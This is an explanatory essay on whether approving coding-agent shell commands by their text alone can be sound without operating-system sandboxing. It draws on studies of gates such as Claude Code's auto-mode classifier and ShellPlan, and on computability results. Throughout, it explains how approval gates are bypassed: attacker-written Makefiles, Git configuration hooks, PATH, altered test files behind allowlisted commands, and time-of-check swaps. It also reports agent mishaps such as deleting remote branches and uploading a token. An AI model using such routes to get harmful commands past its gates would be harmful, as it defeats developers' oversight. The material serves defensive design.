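# Whether Approving Shell Commands by Their Text Can Be Sound Without Operating-System Isolation

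## What command approval decides and what soundness means

A coding agent is a program that lets a large language model read and edit a software project's files and run commands to search, build and test. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI are widely used examples. The commands usually go through a shell, such as Bash, which takes a line of text and starts the programs it names. The commands run on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions, so a mistaken or hijacked agent can delete, change or send away anything the developer could.

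Most of these products therefore put an approval gate between the model and the shell. The gate receives the command string, the text the agent proposes to pass to the shell, and returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". "Ask" means the gate escalates the command to a person or another reviewer. Researchers and attackers keep finding ways around such gates. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) counted 171 public security advisories about bypassed shell approval between July 2025 and October 2026, 58 in ten mainstream agents and 113 in OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

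People who build and attack these systems disagree about whether checking a command's text is enough. Some think nobody can safely decide from the text whether a command may run, and that the operating system has to limit which files, network addresses and processes it can reach. Others think a careful parser and a short list of well-understood commands are enough for ordinary development work.

### One command from proposal to system call

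When a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug, the model might edit a file and then output a request to use the shell tool with the string `npm test`. This command uses npm, the package manager for JavaScript projects, to run whatever the project has set up as its tests.

According to Anthropic's documentation, before Claude Code runs a shell command, it splits the string at the operators that join several commands and strips a fixed set of wrappers, such as one that sets a time limit. It then checks each remaining piece against the developer's deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules. A built-in set of read-only commands, including `ls` and `cat`, needs no rule. `npm test` is not in that set, so in Manual mode the developer sees a prompt and can answer "yes", "no", or "yes, and don't ask again". The last answer saves an allow rule, so the command then runs in that repository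 without a prompt.

After approval, the software around the model hands the string to a shell. In all eight production agents that Li tested, the gate parses the string with its own parser and the shell then parses the same raw string again, so approval and execution depend on separate readings. Bash looks up a program called npm and asks the kernel, the core of the operating system, to start it. Such a request is a system call, and a program must make one to open a file, connect to another machine or start another program. npm opens the project's `package.json` file, finds the line that defines "test", and starts a second shell to run that line. The second shell starts a test runner, which loads the test files and the libraries they import, and all of that code makes its own system calls.

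The gate checked the command once, before the first of these steps. The AI Red Team at the chipmaker NVIDIA, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, bases its argument on this point in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. The team writes that an application can intercept a command and its arguments but cannot see what happens once a subprocess takes over.

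### Rules, reviewers and isolation

Rules on the text are the oldest control and take the fewest resources. An allowlist names commands or patterns that may run without an approval request, and a denylist names those that may not run. Some rule sets also classify commands. For example, the classifier in the open-source file *shell_risk.rs* allows commands it can prove are read-only and sends everything it cannot prove safe for approval.

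A reviewer, who may be the developer at the prompt or a second language model, can replace the rules or handle the commands they leave undecided. Claude Code's "auto mode" uses a model. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the output of its tools. The agent therefore cannot argue the classifier into a bad decision, and text planted in a file or web page does not reach the classifier through a tool's output. *CARE* (2026) describes a system that combines both approaches. Static rules settle the clear cases, and a further stage reviews each remaining command on its own, before it has any side effect.

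Soundness depends less on whether the reviewer is a rule, a model or a person than on what information the reviewer has. A text-only approver has the command string but not the files and settings the command will use. A developer who approves `npm test` without opening the project's files is a text-only approver, and so is a pattern that matches those two words. Anthropic has been moving its classifier away from text-only approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier now receives the repository's current status before a command that could discard uncommitted work. It also checks whether the destination of a push is public or private, because the same push can be routine or a leak depending on the destination.

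With operating-system isolation, also called sandboxing, the kernel limits the files, network connections and processes that a command and its child processes can reach, whatever the command's text. It is one form of execution monitor, a mechanism that watches a program's actions as they occur and stops the program before a prohibited one. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, part of the documentation for the code editor VS Code, explains that approval determines whether an action may run without confirmation, while sandboxing determines which resources the process can access when it runs. OpenAI's Codex has one setting for what the agent can access and another for when it must ask for approval, as the UT Austin course slides *Permissions and sandboxing* point out.

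### State, effect and policy

In Li's notation, *s* is a command string and σ is the state in which it runs. The state consists of the workspace (the project directory in which the agent works), the rest of the file system, and the environment variables that the new process inherits. It therefore includes configuration files and installed programs, wherever they are on disk. Eff(*s*, σ) is the set of effects that occur when Bash executes *s* in σ without confinement.

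An effect is something a command does when it runs: starting a process, reading or changing a file, or opening a network connection. Li measured only the processes launched and the lasting changes to files. Reading files outside the workspace was out of scope, and the test containers had no network. Li's results therefore cover damage and unwanted execution, but not whether an approved command could read a secret and send it away.

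An effect policy, written Π, divides effects into permitted and prohibited. Small choices by whoever writes the policy can change whether a command violates it. For example, `git status`, which lists the files changed since the last commit in the version-control system Git, sometimes refreshes an index file that Git keeps for its own use. That refresh violates a policy that prohibits every lasting change to a file. When Li replayed recorded agent sessions through a strict gate called ShellPlan, the gate admitted 348 commands under such a read-only policy, and five of them violated it by refreshing the index. When the policy made an exception for the index, none of the same 348 commands violated it.

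The gate is a function δ that maps each string to allow, ask or deny. Li calls it a violation when δ(*s*) is "allow" and Eff(*s*, σ) contains a prohibited effect.

- A gate is **sound** if it never allows a command that has a prohibited effect in the state in which it runs. In symbols: for every string *s* and every state σ under consideration, if δ(*s*) = allow, then Eff(*s*, σ) contains no effect that Π prohibits.
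- A gate is **complete** if it never refuses a command that has only permitted effects. In an unattended session "ask" amounts to a refusal, because nobody is there to answer.

Eff takes both a command string and a state. Because δ takes only the string, a text-only approver has to give the same answer for that string in every state, even though its effects can differ between states.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a gate that refuses every command never allows a harmful one, but such a gate is useless. A gate that allows every command is complete but offers no protection. The important question is whether a sound gate can allow enough ordinary work that developers keep it switched on.

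In Li's measurements on one collection of shell commands, ShellPlan allowed none of the 316 commands that did more than read, and it escalated 12 of the 161 that only read. Under the same policy, the vendors' gates that escalated fewer than 4% of the 161 read-only commands allowed between 12 and 53 of the other 316. The share of read-only commands that ShellPlan allows depends on the workload. On recorded sessions from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, it allowed 343 of 456 read-only steps. On sessions from OpenHands, another coding agent, it allowed none of 108, so it would have been safe but of no practical use to developers using that agent. OpenHands began every command with a change of directory, which ShellPlan does not handle.

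### Sound against what

The definition of soundness refers to "every state under consideration", and the choice of those states depends on what the gate is supposed to protect against.

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager and go beyond what the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake, such as assuming a shared resource exists only for tests. Prompt injection may have steered it away from the user's task through instructions planted in a file, web page or tool output. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own.

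Most of the incidents that Anthropic describes from its own log involve overeagerness or honest mistakes. In one, an agent deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In cases like these, the command does roughly what its text suggests, and the hard part is knowing whether the user wanted it. A text-only approver with a record of the user's requests can help here. Nobody has arranged the project's files to deceive it, so the relevant states are the ones projects are ordinarily in.

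An attacker who can plant text in a repository for prompt injection can often plant files there as well. Li's threat model assumes that the attacker controls all untrusted text the agent reads, along with the files, symbolic links, Git metadata and local scripts inside the workspace. It assumes that inherited environment variables, configuration outside the workspace and programs installed outside it are trustworthy. For a gate to be sound in this sense, its guarantee must hold in any state an attacker can create inside the project. The guarantee no longer applies if the attacker also controls a program on the developer's search path, even though the gate has made no error under its own assumptions.

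A rule can protect against accidents and still fail against an adversary. The UT Austin slides illustrate this with deny rules. A rule against a destructive command stops a careless agent that types the command in its usual form, but it doesn't stop a script that performs the same deletion, which is what an attacker would use. According to Anthropic's documentation, a deny or ask rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Allow rules have a corresponding weakness. If `npm test` is on the allowlist, an honest agent runs the developer's tests, but an attacker who has added a file to the test directory controls what the approved command does.

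The agent can also change the state. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a classifier call, which Anthropic justifies by noting that version control makes such edits easy to review. A later command may execute the edited file. Anthropic instructs the classifier to look at what the agent wrote before letting the agent run it, so the classifier has to reconstruct part of the state from the session history.

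### What four commands show on their face

Four ordinary commands differ a good deal in how far their text settles their effects.

| Command | What the text settles | What depends on the state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `ls` (list a directory) | The shell prints the names of files in the current directory | Which program the shell finds under the name `ls` |
| `git status` | Git compares the working files with its records and prints the differences | Whether the repository's settings make Git start other programs; whether Git refreshes its index |
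| `npm test` | npm runs the project's script named "test" | The script, the test files, the installed libraries, and every effect of all three |
| `python script.py` | The Python interpreter executes the named file | Everything the file does |

Li trusts programs installed outside the workspace, which removes the slight dependence that remains for `ls`. Claude Code treats `ls` as read-only and runs it without an approval prompt.

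Even `git status`, which nearly every allowlist includes, can be unsafe, because a repository's settings can make Git launch helper programs. The safety of the command therefore depends on who wrote those settings. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which documents the design decisions behind one such system, gives four conditions that a status command must meet to count as read-only. The command must not use options that redirect Git to another folder or configuration, include a change of directory, or first create Git's own storage files. The fourth condition is that neither the folder nor its parents contain the files of a bare repository (one with no working copy) or a link to a store that nobody has verified. A gate can check the first three conditions by reading the command string, but it has to inspect the disk to check the fourth. Claude Code similarly asks for approval when a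 command both moves to a different directory and runs Git there, since Git may then execute that directory's hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at set moments.

The text `npm test` names a procedure that the project defines. The classifier in *shell_risk.rs* treats it as a bounded write, a command that writes only to well-known places for build and test files. Tests normally do this, but nothing in the string enforces it. Claude Code asks before running it until the developer approves it. Li excludes npm from ShellPlan's proof of containment because npm executes project code.

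`python script.py` and `npm test` both run whatever code the project contains, though the Python command makes this more obvious. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's rules on reading and editing files do not apply to a script that opens files itself. When Claude Code enters auto mode, it sets aside any allow rule that covers an interpreter in general, along with rules for package managers' run commands, because such rules would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. Anthropic concedes that no list of such rules will be complete.

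### Why commands run without asking at all

A designer could avoid the whole problem by sending every command to the developer for approval, and products did roughly that at first. Anthropic found that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It says that people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which it calls approval fatigue. Automatic approval is a response to this problem.

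A careful reviewer would also approve nearly all commands if nearly all of them were harmless, so the 93% approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. In August 2026, Anthropic put the rate at 97% and published an experiment that gives better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

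Anthropic ran this study to justify making auto mode the default. The testers had none of their own code at stake in the test environment, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Even after a generous correction, human review falls far short of what a designer assumes when the gate returns "ask".

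Many developers avoid the prompts by skipping permission checks or writing rules that allow commands automatically. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing any command.

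Escalation therefore takes time and can also reduce safety. Users who are asked too often learn to approve commands without reviewing them. Any defense of a strict gate that relies on sending doubtful cases to a person has to account for how many there will be.

### The argument for isolation, premise by premise

The case against approval by text alone has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The effects of a command depend on the state as well as on the text, and a text-only approver does not have the state in view.
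2. When a command runs an arbitrary program, no general procedure can decide in advance what the program will do, even with the program's full text at hand.
3. The commands that remain once a gate has refused everything caught by premises 1 and 2 are too few for real development work.
4. Operating-system isolation does not share these limits, because the kernel checks each system call as the program makes it.
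5. Therefore approval needs isolation: a gate without it will be either unsound or too restrictive to use.

The conclusion does not follow from premises 1 and 2 alone. They show that a sound gate must refuse many commands, which a gate is free to do. Premise 3 is needed to show that refusing so many commands makes the gate impractical, and it is an empirical claim about how developers and agents work. The conclusion also assumes that nothing short of isolation would solve this problem. A gate might inspect the relevant files before deciding, or run the command on a disposable copy of the project and judge the result.

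NVIDIA's red team treats kernel-level limits on network connections and on writes outside the workspace as mandatory. It expects these limits to make blocks on individual commands redundant, though still useful as a second line of defence if someone has misconfigured the sandbox. The programmer Simon Willison took a similar view on his blog in March 2026, on the day Anthropic announced auto mode. He wanted a sandbox that restricts files and network connections deterministically, and said he trusted that far more than protection by a model.

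On the other side, Li makes the most careful case that a strict gate can bound effects without a sandbox. ShellPlan accepts only a limited subset of Bash, translates the string once into a plan, and launches the programs in that plan directly, so no shell parses the text again. For about twenty common utilities, and assuming those utilities behave as specified, Li proves a limit on which processes an approved plan can start and which files it can write. Against premise 3, Li reports that six frontier models, each given six standard development tasks, completed all 36 runs both with and without the gate. The four smaller models completed 17 of 24 runs without the gate and 13 of 24 with it.

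Two features of Li's design narrow the disagreement. ShellPlan reads the repository's Git configuration before it launches Git, so it is not a text-only approver, and in that respect Li accepts premise 1 and works around it. Li also does not argue against sandboxes. One of the study's design requirements is that approving a command must never loosen the operating system's limits on it. Li found that Codex CLI violated this requirement, because a matching allow rule switched the sandbox off.

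Premise 4 also has critics, who mostly object to the burden of sandboxing. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring and any task that requires the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Microsoft warns that its sandbox does not protect credentials the developer deliberately passes in, and that the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside the sandbox, under the ordinary permission checks.

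## Why the same command text can have different effects

The argument for isolation starts from the claim that a command's effects depend on state a text-only approver does not have. Suppose a string *s* has a prohibited effect in state σ₁ but only permitted effects in state σ₂, and the two states differ only in a file the command uses. The approver receives the same string in both states, so its answer δ(*s*) is the same. If the answer is "allow", the approver permits the prohibited effect in σ₁ and is unsound. If the answer is "ask" or "deny", it fails to allow a harmless command in σ₂ and is incomplete.

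If a command is safe in one system state and harmful in another, a text-only approver can still be sound by refusing it in every state. The more useful commands this applies to, the more useful work the approver blocks.

### Two Makefiles

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with `make`, a build tool that runs the commands a project lists in a file called a Makefile. A user asks the agent to remove the build output and recompile the project, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. This runs whatever the Makefile lists under "clean" and, if that succeeds, the default build. Two workspaces differ only in their Makefile. In workspace A, "clean" deletes the source directory and `.git`, which holds the project's history, so the developer can't restore the source from local history. In workspace B, "clean" deletes only the build directory, which the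 default build then recreates.

| | Workspace A | Workspace B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What "clean" deletes | Source files and Git history | Build output |
| Gate answers "allow" | Unsound | Correct |
| Gate answers "ask" or "deny" | Correct | Incomplete |

This proof doesn't need computability theory. Both Makefiles can be a few lines long, and anyone who read them would easily see the difference. The approver lacks that information, and better reasoning cannot supply it. The proof therefore applies equally to a pattern matcher, an expert developer and the strongest language model. Random variation in a model's answers doesn't help either. A model that allows the command with probability *p* makes a mistake in workspace A with probability *p* and in workspace B with probability 1 − *p*. A stricter prompt lowers the first probability and raises the second by the same amount.

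Most targets called "clean" presumably delete build output, so a text-only approver that always allowed this command would seldom be wrong in ordinary projects. But in a repository whose Makefile an attacker wrote, the attacker decides which of the two workspaces the command runs in.

The proof also covers approvers that receive more than the command, provided their inputs are the same in both workspaces. Claude Code's auto-mode classifier, which does not receive tool output, can have identical inputs in A and B if the Makefile came with the repository. If the agent wrote the Makefile during the session, the classifier receives that edit. Wu and colleagues later built a benchmark from pairs of tasks with identical text. Approvers without evidence of a command's effects tended to block both tasks in a pair or neither.

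### Where the hidden state sits

The effect of a `make` command can depend on the contents of a project file called a makefile. According to the manual for GNU make, a widely used version of the tool, when the command doesn't name a makefile, make tries `GNUmakefile`, `makefile` and `Makefile`, in that order. An approver who opens `Makefile` therefore has to check first that neither of the other two exists. If make finds none of them, it uses its built-in rules. Naming the file in the command determines which file make reads, but not what the file contains. The manual also says that a target, such as `clean` in `make clean`, can be the name of an action, in which case make runs whatever commands are listed under that name.

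Recipes can call scripts, and scripts can load further files. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, traced such chains in 20 public repositories, starting mostly from files that automate building, releasing or deploying. Between 2 and 44 files determined the outcome of a single run, with a median of 5. Hossen looked for repositories with such chains, so these figures describe projects of that kind and give little indication of how common they are.

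Other tools read configuration files that are not named in the command. According to Git's manual, Git reads a system-wide file, then the user's files, then the repository's file, and in some setups one more for the working copy. When several files set the same option, Git uses the last value it reads, so a repository's setting normally overrides the user's. The manual's sample configuration sets an external program for producing diffs, and with such a setting `git diff` runs that program even though its name is not in the command.

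Git accepts most options from any of these files, but it accepts certain options only from what its manual calls protected configuration: the system file, the user's files and settings that come with the command itself. An attacker who controls any of those can do plenty of harm without Git, so ignoring them would add little protection. When Git's developers introduced the term, they wrote that an attacker can control a repository's local configuration relatively easily.

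The environment is the set of named values that a process inherits from whatever started it. Git, for example, accepts configuration through environment variables, which override the values in its configuration files. The `PATH` variable lists the directories the shell searches when a command gives only a program's name, so `make` runs whichever program of that name the shell finds first. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (2026) reports that the gate it measures cannot resolve a name without a path, because the platform does that. The gate also cannot carry information from one statement to the next, so it judges a command without knowing about a variable that an earlier command set.

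### Commands whose effects hardly vary

The proof needs two states, one where a command should be approved and one where the same command should be rejected. Some commands have no such pair of states. For example, `pwd` prints the name of the current directory, and `echo done` prints one word. Bash runs both itself, without starting a program, changing a file or opening a connection. The output of `pwd` depends on the state, but its effects do not. Bash allows the inherited environment to redefine both commands, but if it has not done so, an approver can safely allow them based on their text alone.

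A small addition can make a command's effect depend on more than its text. An `echo` that prints a variable may put a password into the agent's context. An `echo` that writes to a file may write to an unexpected location, because a directory in the path may be a symbolic link.

If the approver trusts installed programs, as Li does, the class also includes `ls`. It includes `cat notes.txt` if the policy prohibits only changes, but not if the policy also restricts reading, because `notes.txt` may be a link to a file outside the workspace. Li's read-only policy allows 18 inspection programs besides Git and two others. Of these, ShellPlan runs only `echo` and `pwd` without starting a separate process.

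Fixing a bug takes more than read-only commands. In the 60 recorded agent sessions that Li replayed, tracing identified 564 of 1,457 shell commands as read-only. That figure overstates how many would be read-only in any workspace, because it records what the commands did where they ran, and a different configuration could have made some of them do more.

### Reading the state before deciding

An approver can avoid the proof's conclusion by reading the Makefile. Its input then differs between the two workspaces, so it can refuse the command in A and allow it in B. This works for `make clean` with a short recipe, where the approver can reach the right answer without a sandbox. ShellPlan does something similar when it checks a repository's configuration before starting Git.

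But the approver has to read the right files, and these are hard to identify. Hossen audited 30 candidate lists of the files that decide a run's outcome, following each reference from file to file. Hossen left eight lists unchanged, changed 12 and discarded 10, seven of them because the list could not be completed. Hossen then asked Codex CLI and Claude Code to record the files that a run depends on. The records covered every audited file in 59 of 62 runs, usually by including more files than necessary. But 16 runs on one cloud deployment produced five different sets of files, and two of the records omitted all 42 files that described the infrastructure, though they looked as well formed as the rest. Hossen ran the test in June 2026 with extended reasoning switched off in Codex, so stronger settings might do better, but a gate would still need a way to tell whether a list is complete.

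The files also have to stay the same until the command uses them. Security engineers refer to the interval in which the files can change as the gap between time of check and time of use. *Mind the Gap* (2025) defines the problem for AI agents as one in which an agent reads or validates something and acts on it in a later step, after an adversary or another process has changed it. That study used simulated bank, chat, travel and office accounts, not shells. According to a survey of the field, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the study covered 66 tasks, and its three defences together reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%.

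On a developer's machine, a background process, a second agent or the command under review may change the project's state. Suppose an approver inspects the project once, in state σ, and allows `make clean && make`. The second `make` runs in σ′, the state that `make clean` leaves behind, and `make clean` may have rewritten files that the build will use. The approver would have to work out σ′ from the `clean` recipe, which is easy if the recipe only deletes a directory and much harder if it calls a script. The agent changes the state most regularly, because it edits files between commands and often runs code it has just written.

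A gate can close the gap for files that it opens itself. When an approved command sends its output to a file, ShellPlan checks the path while deciding and again while opening the file, then inspects the opened file instead of relying on its name. Li added to these checks after an audit of an earlier version found that someone could swap a directory after approval. In a stress test of 1,000 rounds, a second process kept changing where a directory on the path led. ShellPlan never wrote outside the workspace, but 741 rounds ended in unhandled errors. These checks don't cover files opened by programs such as make or Git, which open them without going through the gate.

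### Pinning the files and cleaning the environment

A gate can tie an approval to the state in which someone gave it. It records a digest of each relevant file, a short value that changes whenever the file's contents change. Before the next run, it recomputes the digests and requires a new approval if any differ.

This is stricter than current practice. Hossen found that standing approvals in Codex CLI and Claude Code match a command's text and record nothing about file contents. Pinning only the file the reviewer looked at is not enough either. In 5,251 commits across the 20 repositories, 542 changed a file that the run reads, and 296 of those (54.6%) left the approved file untouched. All were ordinary development, with no attacker involved. One repository accounts for 130 of the 296, but without it the share is still 43.6%. Hossen also showed that editing one line in a settings file lowered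 the number of human approvals for high-risk changes from one to zero, while the approved policy file stayed byte-for-byte identical.

Pinning every file that the run reads would have caught all 296 changes, but it would have required a new approval request on about one commit in ten. That seems acceptable for a deployment command. However, a coding agent may edit the same file many times between two commits, so the number of requests within a session depends on whether the agent is working on the pinned files.

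If approval of `make clean` is tied to the contents of the Makefile and anything the recipe calls, it will usually stay valid, because an agent fixing a bug rarely edits those files. Whether this works for a build depends on the recipe. If the recipe only calls a trusted compiler that does not run project code, the source files affect the contents of the output but not where the compiler writes it, so pinning the Makefile may be enough. If the recipe runs a program from the project, the source files determine the command's effects and would also have to be pinned. The approval would then lapse after nearly every change, because those are the files the agent is there to edit.

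A gate can control the environment by starting each command with a short list of known values and a fixed search path. Git supports part of this through variables, described in its manual, that replace the user's and the system's configuration files or skip the system's file. The older method was to unset the variables that locate the user's home and configuration directories, which Git's developers called "quite kludgy" and likely to affect other programs started by the same script. The newer variables still leave the repository's own configuration file in force, which is the one an attacker can most easily control. The gate can override the repository's settings one by one, but its developers have to know which ones to override.

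Cleaning the environment therefore works well for inspection commands, which need little from it, but less well for builds. Many projects rely on the environment to select a compiler or interpreter, sometimes one installed inside the workspace. A fixed search path that excludes the workspace would break projects whose tools are installed there, while one that includes it would let project files determine which program a command name runs.

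### Protecting the pinned state

Pinned files need protection from the commands that run before the next check. In Hossen's threat model, an adversary cannot alter the stored approval record or compromise the checker. Hossen also requires the command to run on the contents that the checker verified, for example from a saved snapshot. Neither condition holds automatically on a developer's machine, where an approved command can normally write to the project, the snapshot and the gate's records.

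A gate can supply some of this protection without the kernel. If the pinned files and the records are intact when a session starts, and the gate allows only commands that cannot write to them, they stay intact after every command. This holds for a session of inspection commands with limits like those Li proves for ShellPlan, provided nothing outside the session interferes.

Checking pinned files against recorded digests fails at the first command that runs arbitrary project code. A test suite can rewrite a pinned file, its recorded digest, or the approval gate's settings. It can also leave a process running that changes a file just after the gate has checked it. Every later approval in that session then depends on state that the gate no longer controls. Keeping the records under a separate user account would prevent much of this, but the kernel enforces the boundary between accounts, so that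 is already a limited form of operating-system isolation. When Li connected ShellPlan to an unmodified Codex CLI, each command ran in a new process under an unprivileged account, with a sanitized environment.

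## What undecidability rules out and what it leaves possible

The two-Makefile proof would not apply to an approver that receives the whole state σ along with the command string, including the source code of every installed program. For `python script.py`, such an approver would have the complete text of the script and of the interpreter. Even if nothing changes between the check and the run, and the approver can run for any length of time, computability theory still limits what it can determine from that text.

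### Rice's theorem for results and for actions

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that if some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always answer, correctly and in finite time, whether it has that property. Computer scientists call such a property undecidable. Rice's theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text. An algorithm can easily check whether a script contains the word "delete", but the answer reveals little about whether the script deletes anything.

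Rice's original theorem is about the result a program returns. It does not quite fit shell commands, because a script can do its harm and then run forever without returning a result. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a version for traces. A program's trace is the sequence of actions it performs on a given input, whether or not it ever stops. A policy is behavioural if it gives the same verdict on any two programs that have the same traces on every input. Every behavioural policy that forbids some programs and permits others is undecidable.

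The policy "never write outside the workspace" is behavioural, but limiting it to a program's first thousand steps makes it non-behavioural, because two programs can perform the same actions at different speeds. An approver can decide the limited policy by running the program for a thousand steps.

### A script that is safe only if another program never stops

The proof rests on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide, for every program *M* and input *w*, whether *M* eventually stops on *w*. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program *G* that takes a program's text, uses the algorithm to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, *G* would then stop if and only if it ran forever, which is a contradiction.

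An approver that judged every script correctly would solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program *M* and input *w*. Write a script that simulates *M* on *w* in its own memory, without touching any file.
2. Add a last line that writes a file outside the workspace. The script reaches this line only if the simulation stops.
3. The script is therefore safe exactly when *M* never stops on *w*.
4. Give the script to the approver. If it answers "allow", *M* runs forever on *w*. If it answers anything else, *M* stops.

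No algorithm can answer the halting question for every *M* and *w*, so no approver can be sound and complete for every script and always give an answer. The script in this construction can be short, and the approver can read all of it.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example that needs no abstract machine. A program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which has been an open question since the eighteenth century. Nobody knows of a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program passes every test of practical length. Pérez-Acle ran it for up to a million steps without a violation. As a control, he wrote a program that looked for a square number above one million, and the test caught it at step 1,001.

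Scripts in ordinary repositories do not contain open problems in number theory, but the example shows a different kind of failure from the two Makefiles. There, an approver fails because it has not read a file that any developer could understand. Here, it still cannot answer after reading the whole file.

### Why harm can be confirmed and safety cannot

The undecidability is one-sided, because a procedure that runs each script for longer and longer in a disposable environment will eventually find every script that writes outside the workspace. The number of steps a script took before that write is evidence that anyone can check by repeating the run.

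No procedure can do the same for every safe script. If one existed, an approver could run it alongside the search for harm. Every script is either harmful or safe, so one of the two would always finish, and the approver could decide a question that is undecidable. A script that has run for a billion steps without harm may still write outside the workspace on the next one.

Pérez-Acle builds his impossibility result on this asymmetry. He imagines a gatekeeper with two rulebooks, one for the programs it may allow and one for those it must refuse. His theorem depends on these assumptions:

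- The agent submits programs in a language that can express any computation, with no limit on running time or memory.
- The rules judge only visible behaviour, such as forbidden operations, published output and answers.
- Every verdict must come with finite evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

Under these assumptions, a rulebook can cover every program that performs a forbidden operation, but no rulebook can cover every program that never performs one. Pérez-Acle also considers a confidentiality rule, which requires a program to publish the same output whichever of two secrets it holds, and a responsiveness rule, which requires it to eventually answer every request. For each of these rules, no rulebook can cover all the compliant programs, and none can cover all the violating ones.

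Leaks are harder to confirm than forbidden writes because a program can leak a secret by publishing nothing. Consider a program that publishes 0 at once if its secret is 0. If its secret is 1, it simulates *M* on *w* and publishes 0 if the simulation stops. It leaks the secret exactly when *M* never stops on *w*. An observer still waiting for output cannot tell whether the program is slow or will never publish.

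Most of the ingredients are classical, as Pérez-Acle acknowledges, but he adds a bound on how complicated the missed programs have to be. Given any sound checker, he constructs a program that searches for evidence of its own safety that the checker would accept, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds any. A sound checker can never accept this program, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe. The construction adds only a small amount to the checker's length. He built it for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and it added fewer than 950 characters each time. A larger sound checker therefore still misses some safe programs.

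The analysis also suggests phrasing rules so that a finite record can permanently settle whether a program complied, because a machine can then confirm compliance. "Make a backup before the first write" has this form, since nothing the program does later can change whether it made the backup first. "Never write outside the workspace" does not, since a later write can still break the rule, so a gate has to enforce it by some means other than certifying every compliant program.

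### What watching can enforce and prediction cannot

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) classifies the policies that different kinds of mechanism can enforce. It defines static analysis as any method that accepts or rejects a program in finite time before the program runs. Static analysis can enforce exactly the decidable policies, such as "the program stops within 100 steps". An approval gate that reads the whole state is a static analysis, even if it tries the program out for a while before answering.

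Hamlen and colleagues show that every policy an execution monitor can enforce while the program runs belongs to a larger class, the co-recursively enumerable policies. A policy is in this class if some procedure rejects every violating program in finite time, though the procedure may run forever on a compliant one.

Their example from the larger class that static analysis cannot enforce is a ban on writing to a disk's boot sector, the area a computer reads first when it starts. "Never write outside the workspace" is the same kind of policy with a different protected area. They also consider program rewriting, in which a tool changes the program before it runs so that it cannot break the policy.

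| Policy | Check before the run | Monitor during the run | Rewrite before the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The program stops within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The program never writes to the boot sector | No | Yes | Yes |
| The program behaves as it would if a secret file did not exist | No | No | Yes |

A monitor can handle the script that simulates *M* without knowing whether the simulation will ever stop. It lets the script run and blocks the write if the script reaches its last line. If the simulation runs forever, the monitor never has to intervene. Either way, nothing outside the workspace changes, and the monitor has not interfered with a safe script. Amer and colleagues prove that, in general, a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on a set of actions if the set is specified in advance and the monitor can observe every action and stop it in time. Whether the kernel meets those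 conditions on a real machine is an engineering question.

Hamlen and colleagues point out that monitoring, unlike prediction, may detect a violation arbitrarily late, when the program has already done part of its work, and someone may have to roll that work back. For example, if a script has rewritten half of a project when the monitor blocks its next write, the project is left half rewritten.

Even if a policy belongs to the larger class, a monitor may be unable to enforce it, because the monitor must be able to act in time. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to a program, cannot take it back, and lends it to another program once the first announces that it has finished. The policy forbids a program from using the resource after this announcement. A monitor can detect a forbidden use when it happens, but by then the service may already have lent the resource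 to another program. To prevent this, the monitor would have to determine at the time of the announcement whether the program will ever use the resource again, which amounts to the halting problem. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, adds a related distinction to the theory, between actions that a mechanism can prevent and those it can only observe. For example, if an approved command must finish by noon, a monitor can stop the command but can only observe the passage of time.

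### Why information flow needs more than one run

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), distinguish properties, which each run of a program satisfies or violates on its own, from policies that relate several runs to each other. "Never write outside the workspace" is a property, because each run obeys or breaks it regardless of the others, and a program breaks it if any run does. A monitor can enforce only properties because it observes a single run.

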